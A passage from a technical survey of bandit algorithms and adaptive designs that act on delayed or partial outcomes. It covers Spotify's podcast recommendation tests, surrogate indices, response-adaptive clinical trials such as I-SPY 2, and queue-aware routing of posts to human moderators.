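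The regret bound for each recommendation is

exp(−value of progressive feedback) × σ√(2K ln K / (σ²/s² + N)),

plus a small rounding term. Here σ is the standard deviation of individual results for one show, s is the standard deviation of the true averages across shows, and N is the number of users with complete records. Before any final reward has arrived, N is zero and the bound becomes exp(−value) × s√(2K ln K). A value of 0.36 makes it 30% lower than the bound for an algorithm that ignores the partial records.

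The bound is very loose at this stage. With 200 shows and s = 1.5, it starts at 69 days, more than the 59 days on which a listener could return. Even if partial records explained 95% of the variance, it would still be about 15 days, while recommending shows at random would lose only about 4. Most of the excess comes from the factor K inside the square root, which accounts for each user trying only one show. The bound is more useful as a guide to how much the early signals help than as a guarantee of low regret. The worst-case rates in the previous section have a similar weakness.

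### Simulations and replays

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data with 20 arms and 25 signals, one revealed per round. They set the correlation between an arm's true averages on any two signals to 0.01, 0.16 or 0.64, and compared the impatient bandit with Thompson sampling that waited for complete results. Over 500 runs, the impatient bandit's advantage grew with the correlation, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two regrets closely followed the value of progressive feedback, as the theory predicted. Standard errors were at most 0.88, on a scale where the arms' average rewards had a standard deviation of 1. In a separate test of 5,000 runs, successive elimination with the same prediction model did no better than Thompson sampling, and did worse at a correlation of 0.16.

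The replay experiments used 8.77 million listening records. The prior came from 200 shows released in late 2021, and the algorithms chose among 200 other shows released in early 2022. Each time an algorithm recommended a show, the experiment drew a real listener's record for that show at random. All four algorithms used Thompson sampling and the fitted prior, and made 10, 50 or 200 recommendations a day.

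| Algorithm | What it learns from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed | Complete records, after 60 days | High regret until day 60 |
| Day-two proxy | Whether the listener returned the next day | Good for about a month, then stuck on worse shows |
| Impatient bandit | All daily records so far | Close to the oracle |
| Oracle | Complete records, immediately | Lowest regret |

Each result is an average over ten runs with the same 200 shows, so the error bands reflect the random draw of listeners but not how the results would differ for another set of shows.

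When Zhang and colleagues replaced the fitted prior with one that contained no information about past shows, the impatient bandit did about as badly as the delayed algorithm.

In another replay, 60 shows were available at a time, and a new one replaced the oldest every day. Over 340 days, the impatient bandit had less than half the regret of either the delayed algorithm or the day-two proxy. This setting is as hard as possible for the delayed algorithm, because each show leaves just as its first complete records arrive. It is also realistic for a service that mainly promotes new releases.

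### The live test

Spotify then ran an A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions of a system, with hundreds of millions of users over two months. The test changed the order of podcasts on a shelf of up to 20 shows that the user had not heard before. Both versions ranked shows by

chance of a discovery × expected active days after a discovery,

where active days include the day of discovery. The control version estimated the second factor from complete 60-day records and gave every show that was too new the same fixed value. The treatment version updated its estimates from partial records.

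| Change compared with control | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown to users | +2.15% | −0.02% |
| Discoveries per showing | nearly +30% | slightly lower |
| Active days per showing | over +50% | +7% |
| Return days and minutes per showing | over +50% | over +10% |

Zhang and colleagues report these effects as rounded figures, without standard errors in the text. With so many users, chance differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain a 50% gain. It is less certain that other shows would produce the same gain, since a few hits among the new releases could account for much of it.

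The 30% rise in discoveries is surprising because, for new shows, the control version ranked by the chance of a discovery alone, so it should have done well on that measure. Perhaps its estimates of that chance were also poor for new shows, and the early return visits helped to predict who would like them. Active days rose by 50% and discoveries by 30%, so active days per discovery rose by only about 15%. More than half of the gain in active days came from people trying more of the new shows.

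The test also left out deliberate exploration, which is half of the bandit algorithm. Both versions ranked shows by their average predictions instead of using Thompson sampling. Spotify could do without exploration because its model also learned from new shows that people found through search and other parts of the app, whereas a review team has no such extra source of data.

After further tests on other parts of the app, Spotify adopted the prediction method for all users.

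### The surrogate index

A surrogate index replaces a long-term outcome with a prediction based on short-term outcomes. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) take the method from Athey and colleagues (2019). They define the index as the average long-term outcome of people with the same background and early behaviour in historical data.

The method needs a randomised experiment and two assumptions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that once the early behaviour and background are known, the action gives no further information about the outcome. This is close to the state sufficiency of the previous section. Comparability means that the relation between early behaviour and the outcome is the same in the historical data and the experiment. If the aim is only to choose the best action, the index only has to rank the actions correctly for each kind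 of person.

Yang and colleagues tested the method at *The Boston Globe*, which gave 806 of about 45,000 digital subscribers an eight-week discount. They predicted later revenue from six months of reading and payments, and used the predictions to learn which subscribers should get a discount. After 18 months, they compared this targeting rule with one learned from the actual revenue. The rule learned from predicted revenue earned $8 less per subscriber, with a 95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. Rules that maximised only the revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat offering no discounts. Predicting later revenue from the first month alone also failed, probably because the discount had not yet ended.

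A second experiment, with 95,000 subscribers, added five other offers. Yang and colleagues estimated the total gain from the two experiments at $4–5 million over three years, but they based this figure on the index, not on observed three-year revenue.

Surrogacy can fail even if the action affects the outcome only through the early signal. Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, point out that a hidden cause of both the signal and the outcome is enough to make it fail. Suppose half of a newspaper's subscribers are keen. They always read the sports pages, and 90% of them stay. Without a discount, the others never read the sports pages, and 30% of them stay. A discount leads half of the less keen subscribers to read the sports pages but changes nobody's decision to stay. The true retention rate is 60% with or without the discount.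 The index predicts 90% retention for all sports readers, so its prediction with the discount is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75%.

One safeguard is to test the index on past trials whose final outcome is known. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) develops statistical methods for doing this across several trials.

In the podcast example, an index fitted to individual listeners would be biased and overconfident. Across all listeners, one more return day in the first week goes with (0.36 + 5.4)/(0.09 + 2.25) ≈ 2.5 more return days in total. A show whose listeners average 1.4 days in the first week would therefore get an index of 4.5, and with 10,000 listeners the standard error would be only 0.04. The impatient bandit would predict 5.1, with a standard deviation of 0.9. Frequent returns across a whole audience suggest a good show, whereas one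 listener who returns often may just be keen. Surrogacy fails here because the show still helps predict total return days after the listener's first week is known.

### When a new show is unlike past shows

The impatient bandit does not need surrogacy, but it assumes that new shows come from the same distribution as past ones. A short series that ends after a week breaks this assumption. Suppose its 100 listeners return on an average of 1.6 days in the first week and never again. After the first week, the impatient bandit predicts 5.4 return days with a standard deviation of 1.05, and the index predicts 5.0. The true figure of 1.6 is more than three standard deviations below the bandit's prediction, so the bandit makes a large error even though it keeps some uncertainty.

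The full version of the impatient bandit lowers its estimate as soon as listeners fail to return in the second week. Even the two-signal version predicts about 1.9 days once it has the complete records. The index, by contrast, keeps predicting 5.0 days from the same first week until someone refits it, and refitting will help little if short series are only a small part of the data.

A show that starts slowly has the opposite problem. Thompson sampling soon rarely recommends it, although records from its existing listeners keep arriving and can still raise its estimate. The replay tested both cases only weakly, because the older and newer shows had similar distributions of return days.

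### Stopping a test early

Partial results can also save time when the aim is to find the best arm and regret does not matter. *Best arm identification in multi-armed bandits with delayed feedback* (Grover, Markov and colleagues, 2018) studies tests that give noisy readings of their final result while they run. Its algorithm can abandon a test as soon as the readings show that the arm being tested is not the best.

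The method is a form of successive elimination. It averages an arm's completed results with the mean reading from the test in progress, using that mean in place of the next result. It then calculates a confidence interval that allows for noise in the readings and uses this interval only if it is narrower than the one from completed results alone.

Grover and colleagues tried this on a simulated search among 40 ways of charging a battery. They assumed that a predictor of battery life was available and varied its accuracy. The readings cut the total time by 15.6% on average with one test at a time, and by 20.7% with ten in parallel. In a second task, choosing among 32 settings of an optimisation program, the savings were 80.8% and 87.6%. That program continually reports upper and lower limits on its answer, which get closer together as it runs.

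The method would suit podcasts poorly because it assumes that the errors in successive readings are independent. The average of ten readings would then have about a third of the error of one reading, but ten days of listening by the same person contain much less new information than ten independent readings. Grover and colleagues allow the readings to be too high or too low by a fixed amount for each arm. The algorithm estimates this amount from completed tests of the same arm, so it needs at least one, and a new podcast has none for the first 60 days.

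## Clinical trials that change patient allocation before outcomes are complete

In most clinical trials, researchers decide in advance what share of patients will receive each treatment. Response-adaptive randomisation changes these shares during the trial, so that new patients are more likely to get the treatment that has done better so far. Thompson proposed the idea in 1933, in the work that gave Thompson sampling its name. As at Spotify, the outcome may take weeks or months, so researchers may have to act on early signs. But a trial provides data on far fewer people, and it must end with a reliable comparison of the treatments.

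Statisticians judge that comparison by its type I error rate and its power. The type I error rate is the chance of declaring a difference between treatments that are equally good, and trials usually hold it at 5% or less. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a stated size. Regret measures neither, so a trial that uses a low-regret method can still have a high type I error rate or low power.

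### One allocation update

Suppose a trial begins with a burn-in, a period of fixed allocation, in which ten patients receive treatment A and ten receive treatment B. Six patients recover on A and four on B. Under uniform priors, the success rates then have Beta(7, 5) and Beta(5, 7) distributions, and the probability that A is better is 80%. Thompson sampling would therefore give the next patient A with that probability.

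That is a large shift for a difference of two recoveries. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, describe a common way to soften it. If P is the probability that A is better, the trial assigns A with probability

P^c / (P^c + (1 − P)^c).

Setting c = 1 gives Thompson sampling and c = 0 gives equal randomisation. With c = ½, the next patient has a 67% chance of getting A.

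If the next three results are all recoveries on B, P falls to 61% and the allocation to A falls to 55%. But if each outcome takes eight weeks, the trial will keep giving A to two thirds of new patients until those results arrive.

### Patients in the pipeline

Trial statisticians call patients "in the pipeline" when they have been assigned a treatment but have no outcome yet. Their missing outcomes are what earlier sections called outstanding results. Williamson, Jacko and Jaki (2022) simulated how a pipeline affects a method that plans the whole trial in advance, in *Generalisations of a Bayesian decision-theoretic randomisation procedure*.

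The method starts from dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last patient. With one patient left, the best choice is the treatment with the higher estimated success rate. For every possible set of results, a computer can use that rule to find the best choice with two patients left, then three, and so on back to the first patient. The resulting plan maximises the expected number of successes in the trial, but it may assign so few patients to one treatment that the final comparison has little statistical power.

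Constrained randomised dynamic programming (CRDP) assigns the preferred treatment with probability 90% instead of always, and adds a heavy penalty to its planning if the trial ends with fewer than 15% of patients on either treatment. In the simulated trials of 75 patients, that minimum was about 12 patients per treatment.

The table shows the results when the treatments had success rates of 50% and 10% and every outcome arrived after the same number of further patients.

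| Delay, in patients | Share on the better treatment | Successes lost, out of a possible 37.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 5 |
| 25 | 73% | 8 |
| 50 | about 60% | 12 |
| 75 (equal randomisation throughout) | 50% | 15 |

With a delay of 25, the trial splits its first 25 patients evenly, which loses five successes. The total loss rises by only three, because CRDP would have lost some of those successes even without the delay, while learning which treatment was better.

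Longer delays also raised the power because they left the two groups closer in size. At a delay of five patients, plain dynamic programming put 91% of patients on the better treatment but had a power of only about 50%. CRDP put 81% on the better treatment with a power above 90%. When the success rates were 50% and 40%, CRDP put only 64% of patients on the better treatment at the same delay.

### Why random delays did less harm

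Williamson and colleagues then let each pending outcome arrive with a fixed probability at every step, which makes some delays very short and others very long. This made little difference when the average delay was short. With an average delay of 100 patients, longer than the whole trial, CRDP still assigned about 67% of patients to the better treatment, whereas a fixed delay of 100 would have meant equal randomisation to the end.

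The reason is that many outcomes can arrive early even when the average delay is 100 patient arrivals. Each pending outcome has about a 1% chance of arriving before the next patient, so the chance that at least one arrives grows as more outcomes are pending. By the time the trial assigns its 13th patient, there is a 54% chance that at least one outcome has arrived. By the time it assigns its last patient, about 22 have arrived on average. When the success rates are as far apart as 50% and 10%, the early outcomes are often enough to identify the better treatment well before the trial ends.

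This matches the earlier finding that regret depends on how soon a good share of results arrives, not on the average delay. Both assume that the delays are unrelated to the outcomes.

The benefit may be small in real trials, which usually measure a yes/no outcome at a fixed time after treatment. Uneven recruitment would not produce the same effect, because if patients arrived at random but every outcome took equally long, a delay averaging 100 patients would almost never fall below 75. Waits in an expert's queue match the simulation more closely.

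### Planning for fewer decisions

CRDP's plan for 75 patients assumes that all earlier outcomes are known at each decision. With a fixed delay of 15, the trial completes only 60 steps of the plan before it runs out of patients. Williamson and colleagues therefore tried planning for 60 steps from the start, or n − d in general, where n is the number of patients and d is the delay.

Shortening the plan put fewer patients on the better treatment at every delay between 0 and 75, and it raised power only slightly, at short delays. The cause was the minimum of 12 patients per treatment. The plan tends to put off meeting this minimum until the end, when it assigns a run of extra patients to the worse treatment. Under the original plan, a delayed trial never reaches that stage, and the even split at the start has often met the minimum already. The shortened plan does reach that stage, so the extra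 assignments return. It also ignores patients whose outcomes are still pending at the end, so it enforces a stricter minimum than the trial needs.

One remedy is to lower the minimum by the number of pipeline patients likely to be on the worse treatment. In simulations without the minimum or the 90% rule, the two planning horizons performed about equally well.

### An early response in a depression trial

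An older method, the randomised play-the-winner rule, works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each of two treatments. Staff draw a ball to choose the next patient's treatment, then put the ball back. They add another ball of that colour if the treatment succeeds, or one of the other colour if it fails. Late outcomes are easy to handle because staff can add the ball whenever the outcome arrives.

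Robertson and colleagues describe an early use of the rule in a 1985 trial in newborn babies with respiratory failure. The trial compared conventional care with ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. All 11 babies on ECMO survived, and the only baby on conventional care died. The comparison convinced few people because it had only one control patient, and the controversy discouraged adaptive allocation for about 20 years.

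One exception was a 1994 trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine by Tamura and colleagues. It used the same rule but began with a burn-in to keep the control group from being too small. According to Williamson and colleagues, the main outcome was the change in a patient's score on the Hamilton Depression Scale after about eight weeks. To avoid waiting that long, the investigators updated the urn with a yes/no response that was available sooner.

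How much a shorter follow-up reduces the number of patients awaiting results depends on how quickly patients enrol. At three patients a week, 24 would be awaiting results with an eight-week outcome, and 12 with a response measured after four weeks.

The trial used the early response only to allocate patients. A misleading early response could have sent more patients to the worse treatment, but the final comparison still used the main outcome, measured at eight weeks. This is a safer use of an early signal than the surrogate index.

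### Tumour scans in I-SPY 2

I-SPY 2 is a long-running trial of drugs that breast cancer patients take before surgery. Its main outcome is pathological complete response, meaning that no invasive cancer remains in the breast or lymph node tissue sampled at surgery. In the original design, patients had 12 weeks of treatment and then four cycles of chemotherapy, two to three weeks apart, so the outcome took at least 20 weeks. Patients were scheduled for MRI scans before treatment, after 3 weeks, after 12 weeks and just before surgery (Nguyen, Onishi and colleagues, 2022, *Post-Processing Bias Field Inhomogeneity Correction for Assessing Background Parenchymal Enhancement*).

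The trial's randomisation system used the scans while the outcomes were pending. *Predicting breast cancer response to neoadjuvant treatment using multi-feature MRI* (Li, Newitt and colleagues, 2020) says the input was a series of measurements of functional tumour volume, the part of the tumour that takes up contrast dye strongly. The paper does not give the allocation formula. A trial could use such measurements to estimate each pending patient's chance of a complete response, and count a patient with a 40% chance as 0.4 of a success until her surgery.

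The scans help predict complete response but are far from decisive. Li and colleagues tested models on 384 patients, 30% of whom had a complete response. The model based on tumour volume had an AUC of 0.77, meaning it ranked a random patient with a complete response above a random patient without one 77% of the time. Adding the tumour's diameter, its shape and the contrast uptake of the other breast raised the AUC to 0.81.

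Using the scans to compare drugs also requires state sufficiency, which here means that the same shrinkage implies the same chance of a complete response under every drug. The models did not include the drug as a predictor, so these figures do not test whether this condition holds.

### Two rounds of treatment

I-SPY 2 has since changed to a design that can assign treatment twice, which Norwood, Yau and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial*. A patient first receives an experimental drug for about 12 weeks. An algorithm then combines MRI and biopsy results to estimate her chance of a complete response. If the chance is high enough, she can have surgery straight away. Otherwise, the trial assigns her one of the best existing treatments for her type of tumour. After a similar assessment, she receives standard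 rescue chemotherapy if necessary. Patients whose early scans look poor can move to the next treatment sooner.

In this design, MRI affects the allocation only through the decision about surgery. The allocation formula uses the treatments each patient received, when she had surgery, and whether the surgeon found a complete response. For each sequence of two treatments, the overall response rate is

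θ₁γ₁ + (1 − θ₁)[θ₂γ₂ + (1 − θ₂)γ₃].

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the shares of patients who go to surgery after the first and second treatments. The complete response rates at surgery are γ₁ after the first treatment, γ₂ after the second treatment and γ₃ after the rescue chemotherapy.

Each of these probabilities has its own Beta distribution. Every week, the algorithm repeatedly draws a value for each probability and calculates which treatment sequence would be best. A first treatment's score is the share of draws in which it belongs to the best sequence. The algorithm then softens the scores with a power c, as in the formula above, and turns them into allocation probabilities. It does the same for second treatments, given the first treatment the patient has already had.

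Patients contribute data while they are still being treated. A patient who has just started her second treatment already counts towards the estimate of θ₁ for her first, long before her final outcome is known.

Scoring whole treatment sequences guards against misleading early results. In one scenario that Norwood and colleagues simulated, 40% of patients had a complete response after starting with treatment 1, compared with 30% after starting with treatment 0. But treatment 0 made the next treatment work much better. The best sequence starting with treatment 0 had a final response rate of 71.2%, compared with 55.7% for the best one starting with treatment 1. After the burn-in, the simulated trials favoured treatment 1 for a while, then shifted towards treatment 0 as later results came in.

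The table gives averages for this scenario over 5,000 simulated trials. Each trial enrolled 200 patients over 130 weeks, used equal randomisation until the week in which the 20th patient enrolled, and kept every adaptive probability between 5% and 95%.

| | Equal randomisation | Adaptive, c = ½ | Adaptive, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a complete response | 59.0% | 60.9% | 61.8% |
| Patients whose treatment fitted the best sequence | 24.4% | 33.0% | 37.7% |
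| Trials that identified the best sequence | 63.5% | 69.2% | 68.4% |
| 95% intervals containing that sequence's true response rate | 94.9% | 94.6% | 92.3% |

The gain for patients is modest. In this scenario, giving everyone the best sequence would have raised the response rate by 12.2 percentage points, and the most aggressive version raised it by 2.8. The trial also identified the best sequence more often, because more patients received the leading sequences. Across the five scenarios in which the sequences differed, the most aggressive version gained 1.6 to 3.5 points, or three to seven more complete responses per 200 patients.

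The simulations assumed that all patients follow the algorithm's advice about surgery. They also assumed a fairly cautious algorithm, which recognised 53% of complete responses and wrongly recommended surgery for 10% of the other patients. If 30 of 100 patients have a complete response after the first treatment, the algorithm would send 16 of them to surgery, and 7 of the remaining 70. The trial counts those 7 as failures, although a second treatment might have helped them.

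### What 65 trials did

*Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials* (Wilson, Julious and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 trials that planned to use adaptive allocation, dating from 1985 (the ECMO trial) to 2023. About 83% used Bayesian allocation rules. The median time to observe the main outcome was 56 days, and the middle half of the trials took between 21 and 90 days. With a 56-day delay, a trial that enrols one patient a week has eight patients whose outcomes are not yet known, while a trial that enrols one a day has 56.

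Few trials tried to shorten that wait. Only four used a different outcome for the interim decisions, and in one of them that outcome took as long to observe as the main one. One trial's investigators had concerns about basing decisions on an unvalidated early sign.

About 88% of the trials had a burn-in, which typically took up a fifth of the planned patients. Half of the trials also restricted the allocation, most often by fixing the control group's share.

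Across 36 of the 65 trials, the average reduction in patients from the planned number was 22%, and the median was 17%. The average includes a 92% reduction in one trial that closed after four patients because the disease was too rare. Without that trial, the average is about 19%. These reductions may not be due to adaptive allocation, because more than 85% of the 65 trials combined it with other changes, most often rules for stopping early, and a trial with equal randomisation can stop early too.

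It is also hard to tell how well the allocation worked. Wilson and colleagues found 64 sets of results, some from the same large trials, and only 14 reported how the allocation changed over time. No trial gave the least effective treatment the largest share of patients, but this comparison did not apply to almost three quarters of the results, for example because no treatment worked.

### Lost power, time trends and bias

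Critics of adaptive allocation argue that it lowers power and sometimes sends most patients to the worse treatment. Robertson and colleagues reply with simulations of a range of methods, which show that these problems depend on the method used. In the simulated trials below, 200 patients received treatments with success rates of 25% and 35%.

| Method | Average lead of the better treatment, in patients | Chance that the worse treatment leads by more than 20 | Expected successes |
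|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss for each patient | 0 | 6.9% | 60 |
| Thompson sampling | 95 | 13.7% | 65 |
| Thompson sampling, with c rising from 0 to ½ | 50 | 3.8% | 63 |
| A method that protects power | 17 | 0.3% | 61 |
| Everyone on the better treatment | 200 | 0% | 70 |

The method that protects power aims to minimize expected failures at a given level of power. For a yes/no outcome, the better treatment's share is √p₁ / (√p₀ + √p₁), where p₁ and p₀ are the success rates of the better and worse treatments, which gives 54% here. The reply is therefore correct, but this method gains only one of the ten successes that a perfect allocation would add. Thompson sampling gains five, with a higher risk of a large imbalance toward the worse treatment.

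Unequal groups can give a trial more power than equal ones. With a yes/no outcome, the most powerful allocation gives more patients to the treatment whose results vary more. This is the worse treatment if the two success rates add up to more than 100%.

In simulations of urn methods and the method that protects power, delay caused almost no further loss of power as long as more than 60% of the outcomes had arrived by the end of recruitment.

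Time trends are a more serious problem. Suppose two treatments are equally good, but healthier patients join later, so the success rate rises from 40% among the first 100 patients to 60% among the next 100. The trial splits the first 100 evenly, then assigns 80 of the next 100 to A and 20 to B because A happened to do better early on. A's overall success rate will be about 52% and B's about 46%, only because a larger share of A's patients joined late.

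Robertson and colleagues report simulations of this effect in trials of 100 patients with a target type I error rate of 5%. When the control group's success rate rose by 24 percentage points during the trial, the type I error rate reached almost 15% for a form of Thompson sampling and almost 25% for a forward-looking method designed to maximise successes. It stayed close to 5% for the method that protects power.

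As with experts who grow stricter over time, the usual remedy for time trends is to compare patients who joined at about the same time. Another is a re-randomisation test, which keeps the outcomes fixed, reruns the allocation rule thousands of times, and counts how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the one observed. Both remedies can reduce statistical power. Of the 64 sets of results that Wilson and colleagues found, 53 made no allowance for time trends.

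Adaptive allocation can also bias the estimated success rates, even if nothing changes over time. For example, a trial might give a treatment with a true success rate of 50% to one patient, and to a second only if the first recovers. The estimated rate would be 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time, which averages 37.5%. The average is too low because a treatment that starts badly gets fewer patients, which leaves fewer later results to offset the early failures.

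The bias shrinks as groups grow, and it is often small for methods that keep the groups similar in size. Statisticians can also correct for it by weighting each outcome according to the probability of the assignment that produced it. Norwood and colleagues compared three estimates under adaptive allocation in the simulations of I-SPY 2, and a weighted estimate was the least biased overall. Williamson and colleagues found that fixed delays also tend to reduce the bias because they leave the groups closer in size.

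### Designs for late and missing outcomes

Some patients drop out before their outcomes are recorded. *Some performance considerations when using multi-armed bandit algorithms* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens if the algorithm ignores these missing outcomes. Algorithms that favour exploration keep assigning patients to the treatment with more missing outcomes because it looks less well tested.

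This effect can be large in a UCB algorithm. Suppose 50 patients have received each treatment, and 20 of the outcomes for A are missing. A's margin for uncertainty is then √(2 ln 100 / 30) ≈ 0.55, and B's is 0.43. A's bonus is 12 percentage points larger than B's because some of A's patients dropped out, possibly because of its side effects. Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by filling in each missing outcome with the treatment's average so far.

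*Group Efficient Randomized-Adaptive Designs with Delayed and Missing Responses* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) presents a trial design that handles both delayed and missing outcomes. The design updates the allocation once per group of patients, such as everyone who joins in the same week or month. It uses the outcomes received so far to estimate a target share for each treatment, then adjusts the allocation to bring the actual shares closer to the targets. If treatment 1's share is below its target ρ, each patient in the next group receives it with probability 1 − α(1 − ρ). If its share is above ρ, the probability is αρ. With a target of 60% and α = ½, these probabilities are 80% and 30%.

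Zhang and Zhang proved that the share still converges to the target in large trials, provided that very long delays are rare. Missing outcomes increase the share's variance. If 20% are missing from each treatment, the variance in a large trial is 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as high. The proof assumes that successes and failures are equally likely to go missing, so it would not cover trials where patients leave because a treatment isn't working.

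The delay may also depend on the treatment and on the patient. *Covariate Adjusted Response Adaptive Design with Delayed Outcomes* (Ma, Wang and Wei, 2025) uses the example of a trial in Tanzania that offered cash to people with HIV for staying in care. The outcome was a blood test after six months, but many of the 530 participants missed their appointments. A larger share of the results arrived within 100 days of the due date in the group that received cash, and within that group the share was larger for women than for men.

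Their design estimates these delays during the trial and uses them to decide when to assign patients to each treatment. Suppose a trial enrols 100 patients in each of two stages. Results for treatment F arrive at once, but results for treatment S arrive one stage late, so those from second-stage patients arrive after the trial ends. An even split in each stage yields 100 results for F and 50 for S. Giving S to 90 patients in the first stage and 10 in the second, and F to the rest, yields 100 results for F and 90 for S. If outcomes are equally variable under both treatments, this reduces the variance of the estimated difference between them by about 30%.

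In a simulation of the HIV trial, the design gave more precise estimates than standard methods when the aim was statistical power, and fewer failures when the aim was patient benefit.

The approach assumes that, for people with the same traits and treatment, the delay is unrelated to the outcome. This could fail in the HIV trial if the people who miss their blood test are the ones who have stopped taking their medicine. The approach also assumes that outcomes do not drift over time. In the two-stage example, most patients on S join early and most on F join late, so any change in the patients between the stages would look like a difference between the treatments.

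## Queues for human review: moderated posts and language-model answers

An algorithm that decides which items go to a human reviewer causes part of the delay itself, because each item it sends lengthens the wait for later ones until the queue next empties. In the running example, two experts can review 48 runs a day, so every 48 runs that the team sends beyond that capacity add a day to the wait. In most of the earlier problems, the algorithm had no control over the delay. A shopper, for example, may take three weeks to buy regardless of what the algorithm does.

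Sending too few items to reviewers is also risky. An item that skips review gets an automatic decision, which may be wrong, and never gets a label. Because of this selective feedback, an algorithm that stops sending one kind of item also stops learning whether its automatic decisions on that kind are right.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies this problem for posts on a social platform, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) does so for answers from a language model.

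### Deciding which posts a moderator sees

Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in 2023, according to figures that Lykouris and Weng cite. That is four million posts a month per reviewer, so an AI system has to handle nearly all of them without human review.

In their model, each post has a type that the AI system can see, such as text or video. It also has a cost per period, which only a reviewer can see. The cost is positive if the post is harmful and negative if it is benign. Users see the post for a limited lifetime of ℓ periods. The algorithm makes three decisions:

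- When a post arrives, it keeps or removes the post.
- It also decides whether to add the post to the review queue.
- When reviewers are free, it chooses which waiting post they see next.

A reviewer who finds that the automatic decision was wrong reverses it for the rest of the post's lifetime.

The best automatic decision is to remove a type of post if its average cost is positive and keep it otherwise. Let r be the average loss per period that remains after this decision. If half of a type's posts have a cost of 1 and half have a cost of −1, either decision is wrong half the time and r is 0.5. If 95% have a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of −1, removing them all reduces r to 0.05. An immediate review would prevent an average loss of r × ℓ over a post's lifetime.

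### Why reviewing nothing or everything fails

Suppose all posts are of one type, one arrives per period, and the reviewers finish one every two periods on average. If they could review half of the posts on arrival, the loss would be rℓ/2 per period. Lykouris and Weng use this loss as the benchmark for regret.

An AI-only policy never uses the reviewers. It loses rℓ per period, so its regret is rℓ/2.

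A human-only policy sends every post to review, and the queue grows by one post every two periods. If posts live for 100 periods, then after about 100 periods 50 posts are waiting, and clearing them takes another 100 periods. From then on, most posts reach a reviewer only after users have stopped seeing them, so the reviewers prevent hardly any harm even though they are always busy. Lykouris and Weng proved that the regret of this policy is at least rℓ/6 in a long enough run.

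The human-only result depends on reviewing the oldest post first. If the reviewers took the newest post first, they would review half of the posts on arrival and rarely reach the rest, and the result would be about as good as the benchmark. With several types of post, however, reviewers working in this order would not focus on the posts where a review saves the most.

Platforms often send a post to review if its estimated harmfulness falls between two fixed thresholds. This rule doesn't account for the backlog, and it can also pick the wrong posts. A type of post whose average harmfulness is far from the borderline may still deserve review if harmfulness varies widely within that type.

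### The BACID rule

Lykouris and Weng's algorithm is called BACID, for "balanced admission control for idiosyncrasy and delay". It sends a post to review if

β × r × ℓ ≥ the number of posts of the same type already waiting.

The left side is the loss a review would avoid, scaled by a constant β. The right side represents the congestion one more post would cause. For the next review, BACID picks the type with the highest product of queue length and review speed, and takes its oldest post.

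The usual choice of β is 1/√(Kℓ_max), where K is now the number of types and ℓ_max is the longest lifetime of any post. The table uses this value for one of Lykouris and Weng's simulations, in which posts of both types live for 500 periods, so β is about 0.032.

| | Mostly benign type | Borderline type |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost (standard deviation 1) | −1 | 0.1 |
| New posts per period | 0.2 | 0.4 |
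| Loss per period without review, r | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| β × r × ℓ | 1.3 | 5.5 |
| Most posts that can wait at once | 2 | 6 |

The queue therefore never holds more than eight posts. At their fastest, the simulated reviewers finish 0.45 posts per period and can clear eight in about 18 periods. At their slowest, they finish 0.1 per period and need about 80 periods, which is still much shorter than a post's lifetime.

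### Where the square root comes from

If arrivals and reviewing capacity are steady, BACID's average regret per period is at most on the order of √(Kℓ_max). The proof adds two losses, which are as follows if r is at most 1.

Posts that BACID turns away lose at most 1/β more per period than under the benchmark. A larger β lowers this loss by admitting more posts. Posts in the queue also lose something while they wait, and there are at most about βℓ_max of each type, so they lose about Kβℓ_max per period in total. The sum

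1/β + Kβℓ_max

is smallest when β = 1/√(Kℓ_max), where each part equals √(Kℓ_max). If lifetimes become four times as long, this bound only doubles, while the regret of the AI-only policy quadruples.

Lykouris and Weng also proved that no deterministic stationary policy can in general improve on the square root of the lifetime, ℓ, even if it knows every type's average cost. To see why, suppose posts arrive as fast as the reviewers can handle them, and at most q may wait. The queue will be empty about 1/q of the time, which leaves the reviewers idle. Each missed review can add up to ℓ to the loss, and the waiting posts add up to q per period. The total, ℓ/q + q, is smallest when q = √ℓ.

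### The simulation with changing capacity

The simulation in the table ran for 500,000 periods. In every cycle of 5,000 periods, the reviewers worked at full strength for 4,000 and at their weakest for 1,000. Lykouris and Weng compared BACID with five policies that ignored the queue.

Besides the AI-only and human-only policies, one policy sent reviewers only the mostly benign type of post and another sent only the borderline type. Sending only the borderline type still overloads the reviewers. The backlog grows by about 300 posts in each weak phase and shrinks by only 200 in the strong phase that follows.

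The fifth policy matched its admissions to the reviewers' current capacity, sending on average exactly as many posts as they could finish. Chance runs of arrivals still build up a queue, and the reviewers have no spare capacity to clear it. A few hundred posts would probably be waiting by the end.

BACID's average regret stayed close to zero, well below √(Kℓ_max), which is about 32. The AI-only policy's regret works out to about 61 per period. When Lykouris and Weng varied the lifetime from 50 to 500 periods, the regret of the policies that ignored the queue generally grew in proportion to the lifetime, while BACID's remained near zero.

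### Why optimism collects too few useful labels

BACID requires the cost distribution of each type. The standard way to learn these distributions would be to replace r with an upper confidence bound, so that the algorithm sends unfamiliar posts to review. Lykouris and Weng showed that this approach can fail completely.

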